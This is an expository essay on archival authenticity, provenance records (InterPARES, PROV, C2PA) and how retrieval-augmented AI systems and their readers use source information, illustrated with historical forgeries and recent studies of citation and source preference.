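The archival scholar Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), traces a record's reliability to how it was made. A record is reliable if it is complete in form, with a date and signature where the organisation requires them, and if strict rules governed who wrote it and how. A memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office is therefore safer to act on than one emailed straight to an employee. Authenticity depends on what happens to the record afterwards. Showing that nobody has tampered with a record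 does not make it more reliable than it was when its author finished it.

OCR can also transcribe a page with a character error rate of zero and still give a false date, if someone has altered the page. The US National Archives (NARA) holds a pardon that Abraham Lincoln wrote on 14 April 1864 for Patrick Murphy, a soldier convicted of desertion. Someone later changed the final 4 in the year to a 5, which made the pardon seem to be one of Lincoln's last official acts, written on the day John Wilkes Booth shot him. According to NARA's *National Archives Discovers Date Change on Lincoln Record* (2011), a researcher who had won attention for "discovering" the pardon in 1998 confessed to altering it with a fountain pen in a NARA research room.

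### The file and its keepers

Archivists keep each creator's records together, separate from everyone else's, and in the order the creator filed them. The creator is the organisation or person whose work produced the records. The invented 1974 memo therefore stays in file RW/112, even if researchers would find it more convenient under "roads".

The memo's position in the file is evidence about the memo. If the next paper is a reply from Mr Burnell, the memo very probably reached him. The InterPARES research project uses the term "archival bond" for this link between a record and the others from the same activity.

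The method doesn't test individual pages. *The logic of archival authenticity* (Kastenhofer, 2015) points out that archivists usually presume a record is authentic because the records around it are, so a forgery placed in a genuine file seems more credible. Archivists also rarely have time to list every item in a file, which makes an extra one easy to miss.

Archives try to close this gap by recording everyone who has held a file and the date of each transfer. Hilary Jenkinson, an influential British archivist of the early twentieth century, thought that unbroken custody made the possibility of forgery "practically nil". The Lincoln pardon is a counterexample, since its date was changed while it was in NARA's custody.

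In a worse case in London, an inquiry in 2005 and 2006 identified 29 forgeries in genuine government files, according to The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*. One author had cited them in three books about the Second World War. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2008 that someone had slipped them into 12 files after 2000. A historian had written to the archive with doubts in October 2004, but a limited examination reached no firm conclusion. The breakthrough came when the *Daily Telegraph* paid for laboratory tests on five of the documents. Prosecutors decided not to take the case to court.

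*Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) describes how documents in the ancient world counted as authentic because a temple, public office or archive kept them, so people began to deposit forgeries there. Kastenhofer gives a modern equivalent. Between 1986 and 1996, John Drewe sold paintings forged by John Myatt, and he planted invented invoices and letters in art archives, including the Tate Gallery's, to give the paintings a history of ownership.

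Custody records help archivists narrow down when something could have gone wrong. If a microfilm copy made in 1990 lacks a letter that is in the file today, either the camera operator skipped it or someone added it later. A RAG system that indexed only the current file would have no evidence of the discrepancy.

### Judging a document by its form

Diplomatics, the study of a document's form and of the procedure that produced it, developed from seventeenth-century disputes over old charters. In 1675 the scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck set out rules for testing parchments and, by Duranti's account, wrongly condemned a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I. His mistake cast doubt on a whole class of royal charters, most of which belonged to a Benedictine monastery. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered in 1681 with a study comparing the material, ink, script, wording, abbreviations, signatures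 and seals of about 200 documents.

An archivist who doubted the 1974 memo would work in much the same way. She would collect other memos the ministry sent that year and note how they laid out the heading and file number, who had the authority to fix depot budgets, and how officials marked corrections. Suppose every other correction in the file has initials beside it, but the change from £48,000 to £36,000 has none. That would be a good reason to look for Depot II's copy, though it wouldn't prove the change was unauthorised.

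A mismatch can settle whether a document is authentic. Dawn reported that some of the London papers, supposedly from 1945, had laser-printed letterheads. According to one passage of its account, the National Archives judged six of the documents by their formatting, dating and style, but another passage implies that laboratories tested all 29.

A match with the usual form proves much less, because a careful forger copies that form and an office that backdates its own documents already uses it. Kastenhofer therefore describes a finding of authenticity as an informed opinion, which new evidence can overturn.

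Duranti separates three meanings of "authentic" that are easy to confuse:

- A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it.
- It is diplomatically authentic if its form follows the practice of its supposed time and place, and the right person signed it.
- It is historically authentic if what it reports is true.

A record can have an official origin, correct form or true content without having the other two. An official certificate, for example, can have the correct form but false content. Medieval landowners who had lost their charters in a fire sometimes forged replacements with the same content and counterfeit seals to record rights they really held.

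Transcription discards much of the evidence that diplomatics uses. Trevor Plante, the archivist who caught the altered Lincoln pardon, noticed that the 5 was darker than the other digits and seemed to have another number under it. A good colour scan might preserve that difference. A pure black-and-white scan like those in Uruguay's Berrutti Archive would probably lose it, and a transcript certainly would. Software could still run some tests on plain text, such as checking whether the ministry used the prefix RW in 1974 or whether Depot II existed then.

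### The InterPARES requirements

Digital records have no ink or paper to examine, and computers copy them constantly. *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*, by Duranti and Blanchette, recounts that the InterPARES project began in 1999 to work out how to preserve such records permanently and keep them authentic. Its answer was to infer a record's authenticity from evidence of how people had created and kept it.

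InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity is what distinguishes it from all others: its author, addressee, subject, dates, place in a file and any attachments. A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in every essential respect. To support a claim of integrity, the archive needs to know which office handled the record, what kinds of annotation people added and what technical changes it went through.

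The remaining requirements for the record's creator concern procedures, such as limits on who could change or delete records, protection against loss, and a rule for deciding which of several copies is the official one. The more requirements an organisation met, and the more fully it met them, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic.

If the presumption is weak, the archive has to verify the record. It can compare the record with copies held elsewhere or with a register of letters sent and received, study its text, examine audit trails, or ask a trusted third party. For the memo, the obvious step would be to look for the copy sent to Mr Burnell.

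Once an archive takes over the records, it must meet three stricter requirements before it can certify a copy. It must keep custody unbroken, record the date of each copying and the person responsible, and describe how the records have changed since their creation.

#### What counts as unchanged

A record can change and still keep its integrity, as long as the message it was meant to convey survives. InterPARES gives the example of an email, whose text alone may be an adequate copy if the sender, recipients and date are clear. A map, however, would have to keep its colours. By this test, an archive could change the memo's typeface but could not remove the line through £48,000.

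InterPARES also grades copies by how much they reproduce. The best copy is identical to the original. An imitative copy, such as a good scan, reproduces the content and form but is recognisably a copy. A simple copy reproduces only the content, and OCR text is at best a simple copy. InterPARES accepts even a simple copy as authentic if the official keeper attests to it. Duranti calls a simple copy with no date or attestation "highly unreliable", and most chunks in a RAG index have neither.

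When an archive knows that a copy doesn't fully reproduce the elements that establish a record's identity and integrity, it must document this and make the information readily accessible to users. This rule applies directly to digitization, so an archive that knew its scanner had missed the pencilled "Hold until Treasury agrees" would have to tell users.

The requirements were hard to meet even in 2002. The project's case studies found little consistency in how electronic systems stored these details, and many systems did not capture the archival bond at all. InterPARES also warned that a system's controls work only inside that system. They no longer protect a transcript once it is exported to a search index, so any protection has to accompany the text.

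### Checksums, event records and PROV

A checksum is a short value that a program calculates from every bit of a file. An archive stores the value, recalculates it later and compares the two. If they match, the file has kept its fixity, meaning that its bits haven't changed. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the value has 256 bits, so the chance that a random change to the file would leave it the same is about

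$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}$$

A checksum reliably detects damage from a failing disk or a swapped file, as long as an intruder can't replace the stored checksum too. But it can't show whether the file's contents were accurate when the checksum was created. If NARA had scanned the Lincoln pardon in 2005, later checks would have confirmed that the scan was unchanged, even though it showed a false date.

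Harmless changes also alter a file's checksum. Saving the memo's scan in a new image format gives it a different checksum, even if every pixel looks the same, so an archive needs another record to show that the new file came from the old one.

PREMIS, a standard that the Library of Congress maintains, provides a format for such records. Each event has a type, a date, an outcome, and links to the files involved and to the person or program responsible. Entries might show that a conversion program turned the memo's master scan into a smaller file on 3 June 2025 and that a fixity check on the master succeeded the same day. A reader could then follow the file's history, but only through the events that someone recorded. "Success" may also mean only that a program finished without crashing, so an OCR run that returned an empty page could be recorded as a success.

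PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is more general. It describes any history with three kinds of thing: entities, such as a scan or a transcript; activities, which use entities and produce new ones; and agents, who bear responsibility. For a chunk of the memo, the main links would be:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk | `wasDerivedFrom` | Transcript |
| Transcript | `wasGeneratedBy` | Transcription run |
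| Transcription run | `used` | Scan |
| Transcription run | `wasAssociatedWith` | OCR program |
| OCR program | `actedOnBehalfOf` | The archive |

Software can follow these links backwards from a chunk to the scan, or forwards from a faulty OCR program, such as a version that reads II as 11, to every chunk it affected. PROV itself doesn't check that a link is true, so if the archive attaches the transcript to the wrong scan, the chain looks no different.

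### What a signature covers

Anyone can type a false history into a database, so it helps to know who vouches for that history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed histories of documents as well as images, video and audio. Version 2.3 of its *Content Credentials* is dated January 2026.

The C2PA standard records a file's provenance in a manifest. A program collects assertions about the file, such as when someone made it, which tools changed it and whether AI was involved. It then ties them to the file's contents with a checksum and signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can confirm that the key's holder signed those assertions and that nobody has changed them since. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the decision to trust a manifest depends on who signed it.

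A valid signature doesn't make an assertion true. C2PA states that its credentials show only whether provenance data is well-formed, untampered, valid and trusted, not whether it is true. An archive could sign a scan of the altered Lincoln pardon in good faith, and the scan would pass every check. Duranti made the same point in 1995 about electronic seals and time stamps, which can make a carelessly written message authentic but not reliable.

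A valid signature also doesn't show that a file's recorded history is complete. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that someone may modify a file without updating its provenance, and that a later signer can then add a new credential. Users may trust the file despite the gap because they trust the latest signer. Signing also takes some effort, so C2PA recommends creating manifests only at significant points in a file's life and as infrequently as possible. If an archive signed its scan of the memo but never scanned the Treasury letter, the signature would be valid even though the letter was missing.

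In RAG, the signature covers the scanned file, but the AI system uses text that OCR extracted from it. Each chunk of that text needs its own signed record, or at least a checksum that points back to the signed scan.

The same limits apply to records of what an AI system did. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a format for recording the evidence behind each AI answer, and note that a record can be complete, signed and verifiable even when the answer is wrong. A log of retrieved documents can also be misleading. In 118 of 221 selected cases, an older version of their software cut off the passage with the right answer before it reached the model, although the search had retrieved the text. After a repair, the passage reached the model in all 221 cases.

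### Paradata and the InterPARES Trust AI project

A file's metadata might include its title and date, while its paradata covers how people and software processed it. For a transcript of a 1974 memo, paradata would include the rule that told the software to skip marginal notes. Without a record of that rule, a reader of the transcript can't tell whether the memo's margins were empty.

The idea is central to InterPARES Trust AI (2021–2026), the fifth phase of the InterPARES project. In *I Trust AI*, Duranti and Abdul-Mageed say the project's main question is whether AI can do archival work competently while keeping records trustworthy. They argue that archives have mostly borrowed tools built for other purposes, and they want archival principles to shape the tools instead. The project's planned outputs included better software for OCR, handwriting recognition and classification.

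By May 2025 it had 101 partner organisations in 42 countries. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, reports results from several of its studies. The paradata group distinguishes accountability from explainable AI, which tries to show why a tool gave a particular output. Accountability also requires knowing who chose the tool, why, and under what rules. The group therefore asks for two sorts of documentation:

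- Technical paradata includes the model and its version, training data, settings, test results and logs.
- Organisational paradata includes the institution's AI policy, staff training, impact assessments and the rules it had to follow.

Another study looked at a digital twin of buildings at Carleton University in Ottawa to learn how an archive could preserve records of what such a system does. A digital twin is a virtual model that sensors keep up to date. The researchers found many separate systems, run by different departments and contractors, that were connected but not integrated. Each operator had authority only over its own part, and nobody governed the whole. Many of the records changed continuously, so an archive couldn't preserve them as they were.

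An archive's AI assistant could easily have the same problem. One company may scan the pages, another may supply the OCR, and a third may run the language model, and each may keep logs that the others can't see. Duranti adds that, under existing legal frameworks, an AI system isn't the author responsible for what it does. A transcript therefore needs a named person or office responsible for it, even if no human typed it.

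These results are mainly about what to document. They don't measure how many errors the documentation would prevent.

### A provenance record for one chunk

The record below shows what this would require in practice for the chunk of the 1974 memo that contains the budget table. The memo and the record's details are both invented.

| Field | Entry | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Creator and addressee | Works ministry, to Mr Burnell, Depot II | OCR text that has "Bumell, Depot 11" |
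| File and related papers | RW/112, item 14; Treasury letter attached but not scanned | An answer that ignores the Treasury's part in the cut |
| Date | Memo: 14 March 1974; scan: 2 June 2025 | Software that uses the scan date as the memo's date |
| Version | Issued copy, amended on the page: £36,000 replaces £48,000; amender unknown | Use of the cancelled figure |
| Custody | Ministry registry to 1989; unknown to 1991; archive since then | A period in which someone could have changed the page unnoticed |
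| Scan checksum | SHA-256 value of the master image | A damaged or substituted image |
| Transcription | Program, version, settings and responsible officer | A fault shared by every page from the same run |
| Confidence | 0.58 for "II"; 0.99 for the sums | A reading that the software found doubtful |
| Page coordinates | Page 1, with a box around the table | Anything visible on the scan but absent from the text |
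| Known omissions | Pencilled note in the margin, too faint to scan | An answer that treats the money as approved |

Several of these fields are useful only if their contents come from a source other than the transcript. If a cataloguer copied the addressee's name, "Burnell", from the paper, the mismatch with "Bumell" in the transcript exposes the OCR error. Software that filled in the addressee from the same OCR text would repeat the error, so the match would not confirm the name. The version field also depends on a person, or a model that can see the image, noticing the ruled line.

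The custody entry includes an explicit "unknown", which is more useful than a blank because a blank could mean that nobody knows, that nobody looked or that the software lost the answer. Ozturk and Aydiner similarly require the system to record that a measurement is unavailable and why, and never to substitute zero or a default.

Confidence scores need particular care. If $c_i$ is the probability that character i is right, the expected number of errors in a passage is

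$$\sum_i (1 - c_i)$$

A page of 2,000 characters, each read with a confidence of 0.995, should have about ten errors, but only if the scores are accurate. Even accurate scores can be high for a wrong reading. In the earlier example of speckled microfilm, Burnett was five times as likely as Burnell, so a perfectly calibrated model would assign 83% confidence to the wrong name, and a check that flags readings below 80% would miss the error.

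The coordinates are probably the most valuable field because they take a reader straight to the image. They help much less with omissions, since a box around the table draws attention away from the margin.

Some failures would escape every field:

- The typist meant £63,000 and typed £36,000.
- The ministry wrote the memo in April and backdated it to March.
- Someone planted a convincing forgery before the archive received the file.
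- A later memo, in another file, restored the money.
- Depot II spent £50,000 anyway.

In each case, the chunk could have a complete and correctly signed history. Catching the error would require outside evidence, such as the depot's accounts or the Treasury's own copy of the correspondence. The provenance record lists the other offices involved, which can help locate that evidence.

### Provenance as interpretation

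Some archivists object to treating provenance as neutral evidence. MacNeil's *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001) traces the usual tests of records to a seventeenth-century theory of knowledge, in which unbiased people with the same evidence reach the same conclusion and a good record is like a reliable witness. Bureaucracies adapted the theory to their needs through signatures, dates and supervised procedures. Postmodern critics reply that a record helps to construct the events it seems to report. They also argue that the tests favour written records over oral ones and marginalize whatever doesn't meet them.

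Kastenhofer describes how landowners in medieval England often granted property by word of mouth, before people expected a charter. When new rulers came to power, holders without documents risked losing their land, so clergy forged charters for grants that had really taken place. Such a charter fails a test of authenticity based on its form and date.

Archivists also choose whom to name as a record's creator. The archivist Tom Nesmith gave the example of a fur trader's journal written on birchbark in 1802–1803. A catalogue could list the trader or his employer as its source. Nesmith argued that its provenance also includes the Aboriginal communities whose practice of writing on birchbark it followed, and the family, editors and translators who later handled it. In the 1974 example, the field reads "Works ministry" and does not include the people who drove on the unrepaired roads.

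The criticism is strongest when the creator of the records had power over the people in them. The Berrutti Archive, for example, holds the papers of a dictatorship. A flawless chain of custody would show that the regime wrote them, but not that its accusations were true. An AI system that treated good provenance as a sign of truth could rank the regime's well-kept files above a survivor's undocumented account.

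Archivists who follow Duranti can reply that the distinction between authenticity and reliability already rules out treating proof of origin as proof of content. InterPARES also allows for doubt, since its presumption of authenticity has degrees and a certified copy counts as faithful only until someone shows otherwise. MacNeil, who chaired the InterPARES task force on authenticity, does not propose giving up these concepts, but she regards them as products of history that archivists should revisit as ideas about records change.

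Kastenhofer would replace the choice between "authentic" and "forged" with labels for how far archivists believe a record to be authentic. She would also keep exposed forgeries, since they are evidence about the people who made them. Others want descriptions to name more of the people who shaped a record, including the archivists who selected and arranged it. The technical standard PROV can attach an author to each account of a record's history, so an archive could store the ministry's version beside the depot's and show who supplied each.

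The objections are strong against any system that uses provenance to score how true a record is, but much weaker against linking each chunk of text to its source page. An institution's critics need that link as much as its defenders do. For example, a historian who wants to show that the dictatorship's files are biased first has to know which office wrote them.

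## Whether models and readers use provenance information

Search software can use a chunk's file number or date to choose which records to return, a language model can take these details into account when records disagree, and a reader can use them to find the original page. Experiments show clear benefits for search but mixed results for language models. People who read AI answers rarely open the sources.

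### Filtering by date and series

A record can match a question's subject very well and still come from the wrong year. Wu, Yang and Deng (2026), in *ArchiveLens*, describe an assistant for 445 Sanborn maps of Chicago, which insurers used to judge fire risk. The maps date from 1918 to 1950 and show what each building was made of and used for. Software turned these details into searchable records, each with its year, volume and sheet number. The researchers ran 50 questions through three kinds of search and examined the top five results:

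| Search method | Questions with a correct record found | Results from the wrong year, volume or sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 35 of 50 | 47.6% |
| Keyword search with a filter | 42 of 50 | 0% |
| Embedding and keyword search with a filter | 47 of 50 | 0% |

One query was for a building on the 1918 sheets that refined metal and had an underground gasoline tank. Embedding search returned a metal refinery from a 1920 sheet. Keyword search with the filter returned a concrete-block works from 1918, which had a tank but didn't refine metal. Only the combined search found the right building, the Metal Block Corporation.

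The table contains zeros because the software is designed to discard every record that breaks a condition in the question. But the software recognises a year only as a four-digit number, so a question about "the end of the First World War" would set no filter. It also relies on each record having the right year. A vision-language model took the years from the sheets and their file names, and it was right on all 20 sheets the researchers checked.

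Filtering by year doesn't help when a whole collection comes from one year. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) describes a system that searches 3,386 French documents from 1887, drawn from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers. A language model splits each question into parts and assigns each part to either the debates or one of the newspapers. Software restricts the initial search to that source, so that results from a large source don't displace those from a small one. The system runs keyword and embedding searches in parallel. If part of a question has a definite date, a further search ranks documents by how close their dates are to it. The model then accepts each passage, rejects it, or sets it aside to review again, and writes a short reason for each one it accepts.

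On 1,752 questions with known sources, TRACE's top ten results contained 85.6% of the documents needed, compared with 73.4% for embedding search and 64.3% for keyword search. The gain over embedding search was only about one percentage point on questions that needed a single document. On questions that compared sources, TRACE retrieved 67.4% of the documents needed, compared with 30.2% for embedding search.

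It is unclear how much of this gain comes from provenance. Adding the initial search, with its series limits and date ranking, raised the overall figure by 5.0 points, but the same step also introduced combined keyword and embedding search. Lee, Ali and Hwang's 2025 study of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the chronicles of a Korean royal court, provides more direct evidence. Bian and colleagues cite it as showing that filtering by date substantially improved precision in collections with many entries close together in time.

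A strict date filter can also exclude the right document, for example when a newspaper prints a debate the morning after it took place. TRACE therefore adds a day at each end of any period the model chooses and holds the extra results for review. All these filters use a date from the question, which is safer than the general preference for newer records that removed many current answers in the Wikipedia test.

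Even with better search, much still depends on how the model judges relevance. Of the needed documents missing from TRACE's top ten, the search never found 36.5%, and the model rejected another 36.8% as irrelevant after the search had found them.

### Ranking by credibility

Some systems also use provenance to rank sources by how trustworthy they are. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source:

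$$\text{score}(q, d) = \text{sim}(q, d) \times \lambda(s)$$

Here q is the question, d the document and λ(s) the reliability assigned to source type s. In a test on a health collection, the share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the collection had only 120 documents, and their metadata identified the weak sources, so the test shows how much correct labels can help in a favourable case.

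Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tried a harder task. They collected 611 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagreed, and took descriptions of the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. They then used this information at different points in a RAG system:

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
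|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove pages from weak sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Describe each source to the answering model | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Describing the sources improved accuracy a little, while ranking by credibility made all three models less accurate. Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible source may not have the most relevant evidence, and that reducing a description to a single number loses information. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%. Descriptions also raised F1, averaged so that true and false claims count equally, from 66.1 to 68.0 for Llama and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral.

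An archive has even more reason to avoid ranking records by credibility, because a regime's well-kept files could outrank a survivor's account. Filtering by date or series doesn't require judging who is telling the truth.

### Which source a model favours

A model given two conflicting records may favour one source even without instructions to do so. *AuthorityBench* (2026) summarises attempts from 2024 and 2025 to build in such preferences by fine-tuning models on credibility labels or giving less weight to sources with low scores. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) instead measured which sources 13 open models favoured without special training.

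They used invented people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. Each question came with two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to answer A, then added invented sources to both tables and measured the change:

$$\text{shift} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

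Models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured a table with a source over one without. These preferences should help an archive that labels its chunks with their sources, though a general preference for official sources will sometimes be wrong. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

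Repetition overrode these preferences. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to the social media version. Answers shifted by an average of 30 points, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Naming two users above a single copy of the table shifted answers by only about six points, and the models still favored the government's version. The models apparently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people it was attributed to.

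Archives contain a lot of repeated text. Suppose the ministry had sent an early version of the 1974 memo, with the £48,000 limit, to five depots and filed the final version only once. A search could return five copies of the old figure and one of the new. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in the experiment. In an archive, however, a copy in another office's file may be the only evidence that the memo arrived there.

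Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't remove it. Fine-tuning worked better, and when combined with an instruction about credibility, it cut the effect by up to 79% for one small model. Schuster and colleagues also asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the reply was the opposite of what the model had done with the tables. Asking a model how it handles conflicting records may therefore give the wrong answer, so an archive needs to test it.

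The models in this study had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning, and newer models may do better. Even when the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as an option, most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the two tables settled the question.

### Labelling a source and excluding it

An archive can label untrusted text and let the model decide whether to use it, or withhold the text from the model. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared these two approaches in a small pilot on personal archives, which may contain both a diary and an AI assistant's summaries of it. If the assistant later treats its own summary as evidence, a mistake in the summary can seem confirmed.

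The pilot used 32 invented cases about clubs and societies, with questions such as who had said something or whether a person had authorised a registration. The researchers added one or five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record. They presented the material in three ways. One version left out the source labels, one marked each passage with its type and the record it came from, and one removed all the summaries before the model saw anything. Qwen2.5, in a version with only half a billion parameters, answered each question twice with the options in a different order, which made 64 answers:

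| Version | No false summary | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source labels | 37 correct | 36 | 28 |
| Source labels | 45 correct | 34 | 32 |
| Summaries removed | 45 correct | 45 | 45 |

Guessing would get 32 of the 64 answers right. Labels seemed to help when all the material was sound, but five false summaries reduced accuracy with labels to the level of guessing, even though the instructions had told the model to prioritize original statements and records. With five copies, 21 answers changed, 17 of them from right to wrong.

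This is weak evidence about labels in general. The model was tiny, and swapping the order of the options changed its answer in 19 of the 32 labelled cases without false summaries. A current model would probably use the labels much better.

The steady 45 in the last row doesn't depend on the model's ability, because removing the summaries gave it exactly the same text each time. Alpay and Alpay state the principle formally. Let V(D) be the part of archive D that a rule admits for a certain question. If two archives differ only in material that the rule excludes, then

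$$V(D) = V(D') \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{answer} \mid D) = P(\text{answer} \mid D')$$

This holds only if the excluded material cannot influence the answer in another way. A model trained on the summaries may repeat them even if the search leaves them out. In keyword search, excluded drafts could also affect BM25's weights for rare words if the software counted those drafts. An archive can prevent that effect by building the index from admitted records only.

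However, exclusion depends on correct labels, and it didn't help with the 19 answers that were wrong from the start. A rule that removed cancelled versions would also prevent an assistant from explaining what the ministry first proposed, so the rule has to vary with the question.

Software can handle some repetition without excluding anything. Alpay and Alpay propose tracing each passage back through the records it came from to those with no earlier source. Five summaries of one memo then count as a single source. The count is wrong if someone has left out a link between records, and two separate originals may still repeat the same rumour.

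### Cited documents and influential documents

A model's citations are part of the text it generates, so they may not match the documents that affected its answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, try to measure the difference by removing documents one at a time. The system retrieves ten documents and generates an answer with citations. It then takes out one document, generates the answer again and compares the results:

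$$\phi = 0.8\,\Delta a + 0.2\,\Delta c$$

Here Δa is the share of words that the two answers do not have in common, and Δc is the same measure for their citations. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that everything did. Each document gets one of four verdicts:

| | High influence score | Low influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

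The system, using a 3-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 53.5% of 7,405 questions that each required facts from more than one article. Its citations scored 71.6% against the articles that people had marked as necessary, so the model often cited the right articles and still gave the wrong answer.

Those totals don't measure influence. Testing for influence takes 11 answers per question instead of one, so Faizan and Alharthi switched the test off for the full run. Their influence results come from one worked example, which asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right articles. Of the ten documents, the system labelled one as used, one as a hallucinated citation, seven as uncited influential and one as low influence.

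These labels exaggerate the problem. The mean influence score in the example was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Ten scores with that mean fall short of the maximum by only about 0.3 in total, so even the lowest must have been about 0.65 or more. Removing the article labelled a "hallucinated citation" therefore changed much of the answer's wording. The article got that label because its score fell below the threshold, which is normally the median score for that question. Using the median also means that at least half of the documents usually count as influential. A small model may just have reworded its answer each time something in the prompt changed.

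The method would be more useful to an archive if it tracked one fact instead of all the words. If an assistant gives £36,000 as the limit and cites the memo, software could remove the memo and ask again. If the figure stays the same, the model has another source, perhaps a second copy or something it learned in training. Faizan and Alharthi add that an unchanged answer doesn't prove a document had no influence, since removing it may have made the model less certain without changing the answer.

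### A sheet number for every claim

ArchiveLens takes a simpler approach. Its prompt tells the model to follow every factual statement with the identifier of the map sheet that supports it. It also tells the model to state only what the record contains, never to substitute a similar building, and to reply that the information is not recorded if the record lacks it.

The researchers checked 250 answers by hand. For the 200 questions that the maps could answer, the model always cited the right sheet. The other 50 questions asked for details that the maps don't show, such as a building's architect, and the model declined all of them. But on average, only 95.6% of answers were fully supported by the cited sheet, so roughly one in 23 contained something that the sheet did not support, even though the citation was correct.

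One sample answer about a Chicago map gave "Auto St'ge" (automobile storage) as "Auto Stage" and "Priv. Garage" (private garage) as "Pit Garage". It also described the area as the city's "historic downtown core", which no fire insurance map would establish, even though the prompt had forbidden such additions.

A model may follow a prompt's citation rule in 199 answers and ignore it in the next. Software can enforce part of the rule by rejecting any answer without an identifier and checking that each identifier belongs to a record the search returned. It could also insert the identifiers itself, so that the model never has to copy a string such as "chicago_ill_1950_vol_11_p28". None of these measures would catch the "Pit Garage" error, because that answer cites the correct sheet.

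Few direct measurements of provenance use exist for archives. For AI systems in general, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes invented and misattributed references as a shrinking but unsolved problem, and argues that source quality matters more as citation improves. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected 3,481 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. About 9% cited nothing, and the rest cited 8.5 sources on average.

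### Whether readers open the sources

Eight or nine sources are a lot to check, and hardly any readers check them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source the summary cited. People clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. The study observed people's normal searches, so the kinds of questions they asked may explain part of that difference.

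If readers click a source on 1% of visits, an error that only the source reveals would need about 69 visits to have an even chance of being noticed. This assumes every reader who clicks opens the right source and spots the mistake, so the real number would be higher.

People who have a reason to check references do so more often, but still not very often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with worse references. The sample is small, and the systems date from July 2025.

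Looking at the references may not be enough either. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, people who saw references spent more time on their first search task and clicked more, but invalid links in that task had no significant effect on their trust in the answer. Expert ratings of sources didn't clearly help people either. Ge and colleagues gave four language researchers 20 of their disputed claims, and average accuracy was 49.5% without information about the sources and 50.3% with it. The paper treats this as an improvement, but the difference is too small, in a test of this size, to show that the information helped.

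None of these participants was a historian working in an archive, and people who expect to publish their findings probably check more. Bian and colleagues have given 24 researchers at six institutions access to TRACE, which stores the search that found each document and the model's reason for accepting it, but have not yet tested whether this record makes checking faster or increases trust.

Page design may affect whether readers check sources. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, perhaps because a preview takes less effort than opening a new page. An archive that stores each passage's position on the scan could display that part of the image beside the answer. If an answer claimed that Depot II had £48,000 to spend, the reader could then see without clicking that the figure was crossed out in the original.

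### References to records that do not exist

Some readers do follow a reference and find that the record never existed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns about this in its *Important notice*, which lists catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even online platforms that chatbots have invented. The ICRC advises people to use its official catalogue or published research that cites its archives. It also explains that a reference nobody can find doesn't mean the ICRC is hiding something.

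Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples of sources that don't exist, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The Library of Virginia told Vergano that about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email now come from ChatGPT. Some cite publications or unique documents that don't exist, and for staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and will probably limit the time its staff spend on checking.

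Published articles are listed in many indexes, so a cited article's absence from all of them is strong evidence that it was made up. A missing catalogue entry is weaker evidence against an unpublished letter, which may be in a box that nobody has listed item by item. If a chatbot invented a file called RW/118, the reference would look as plausible as RW/112, and an archivist might have to search the ministry's registers to confirm that the file doesn't exist.

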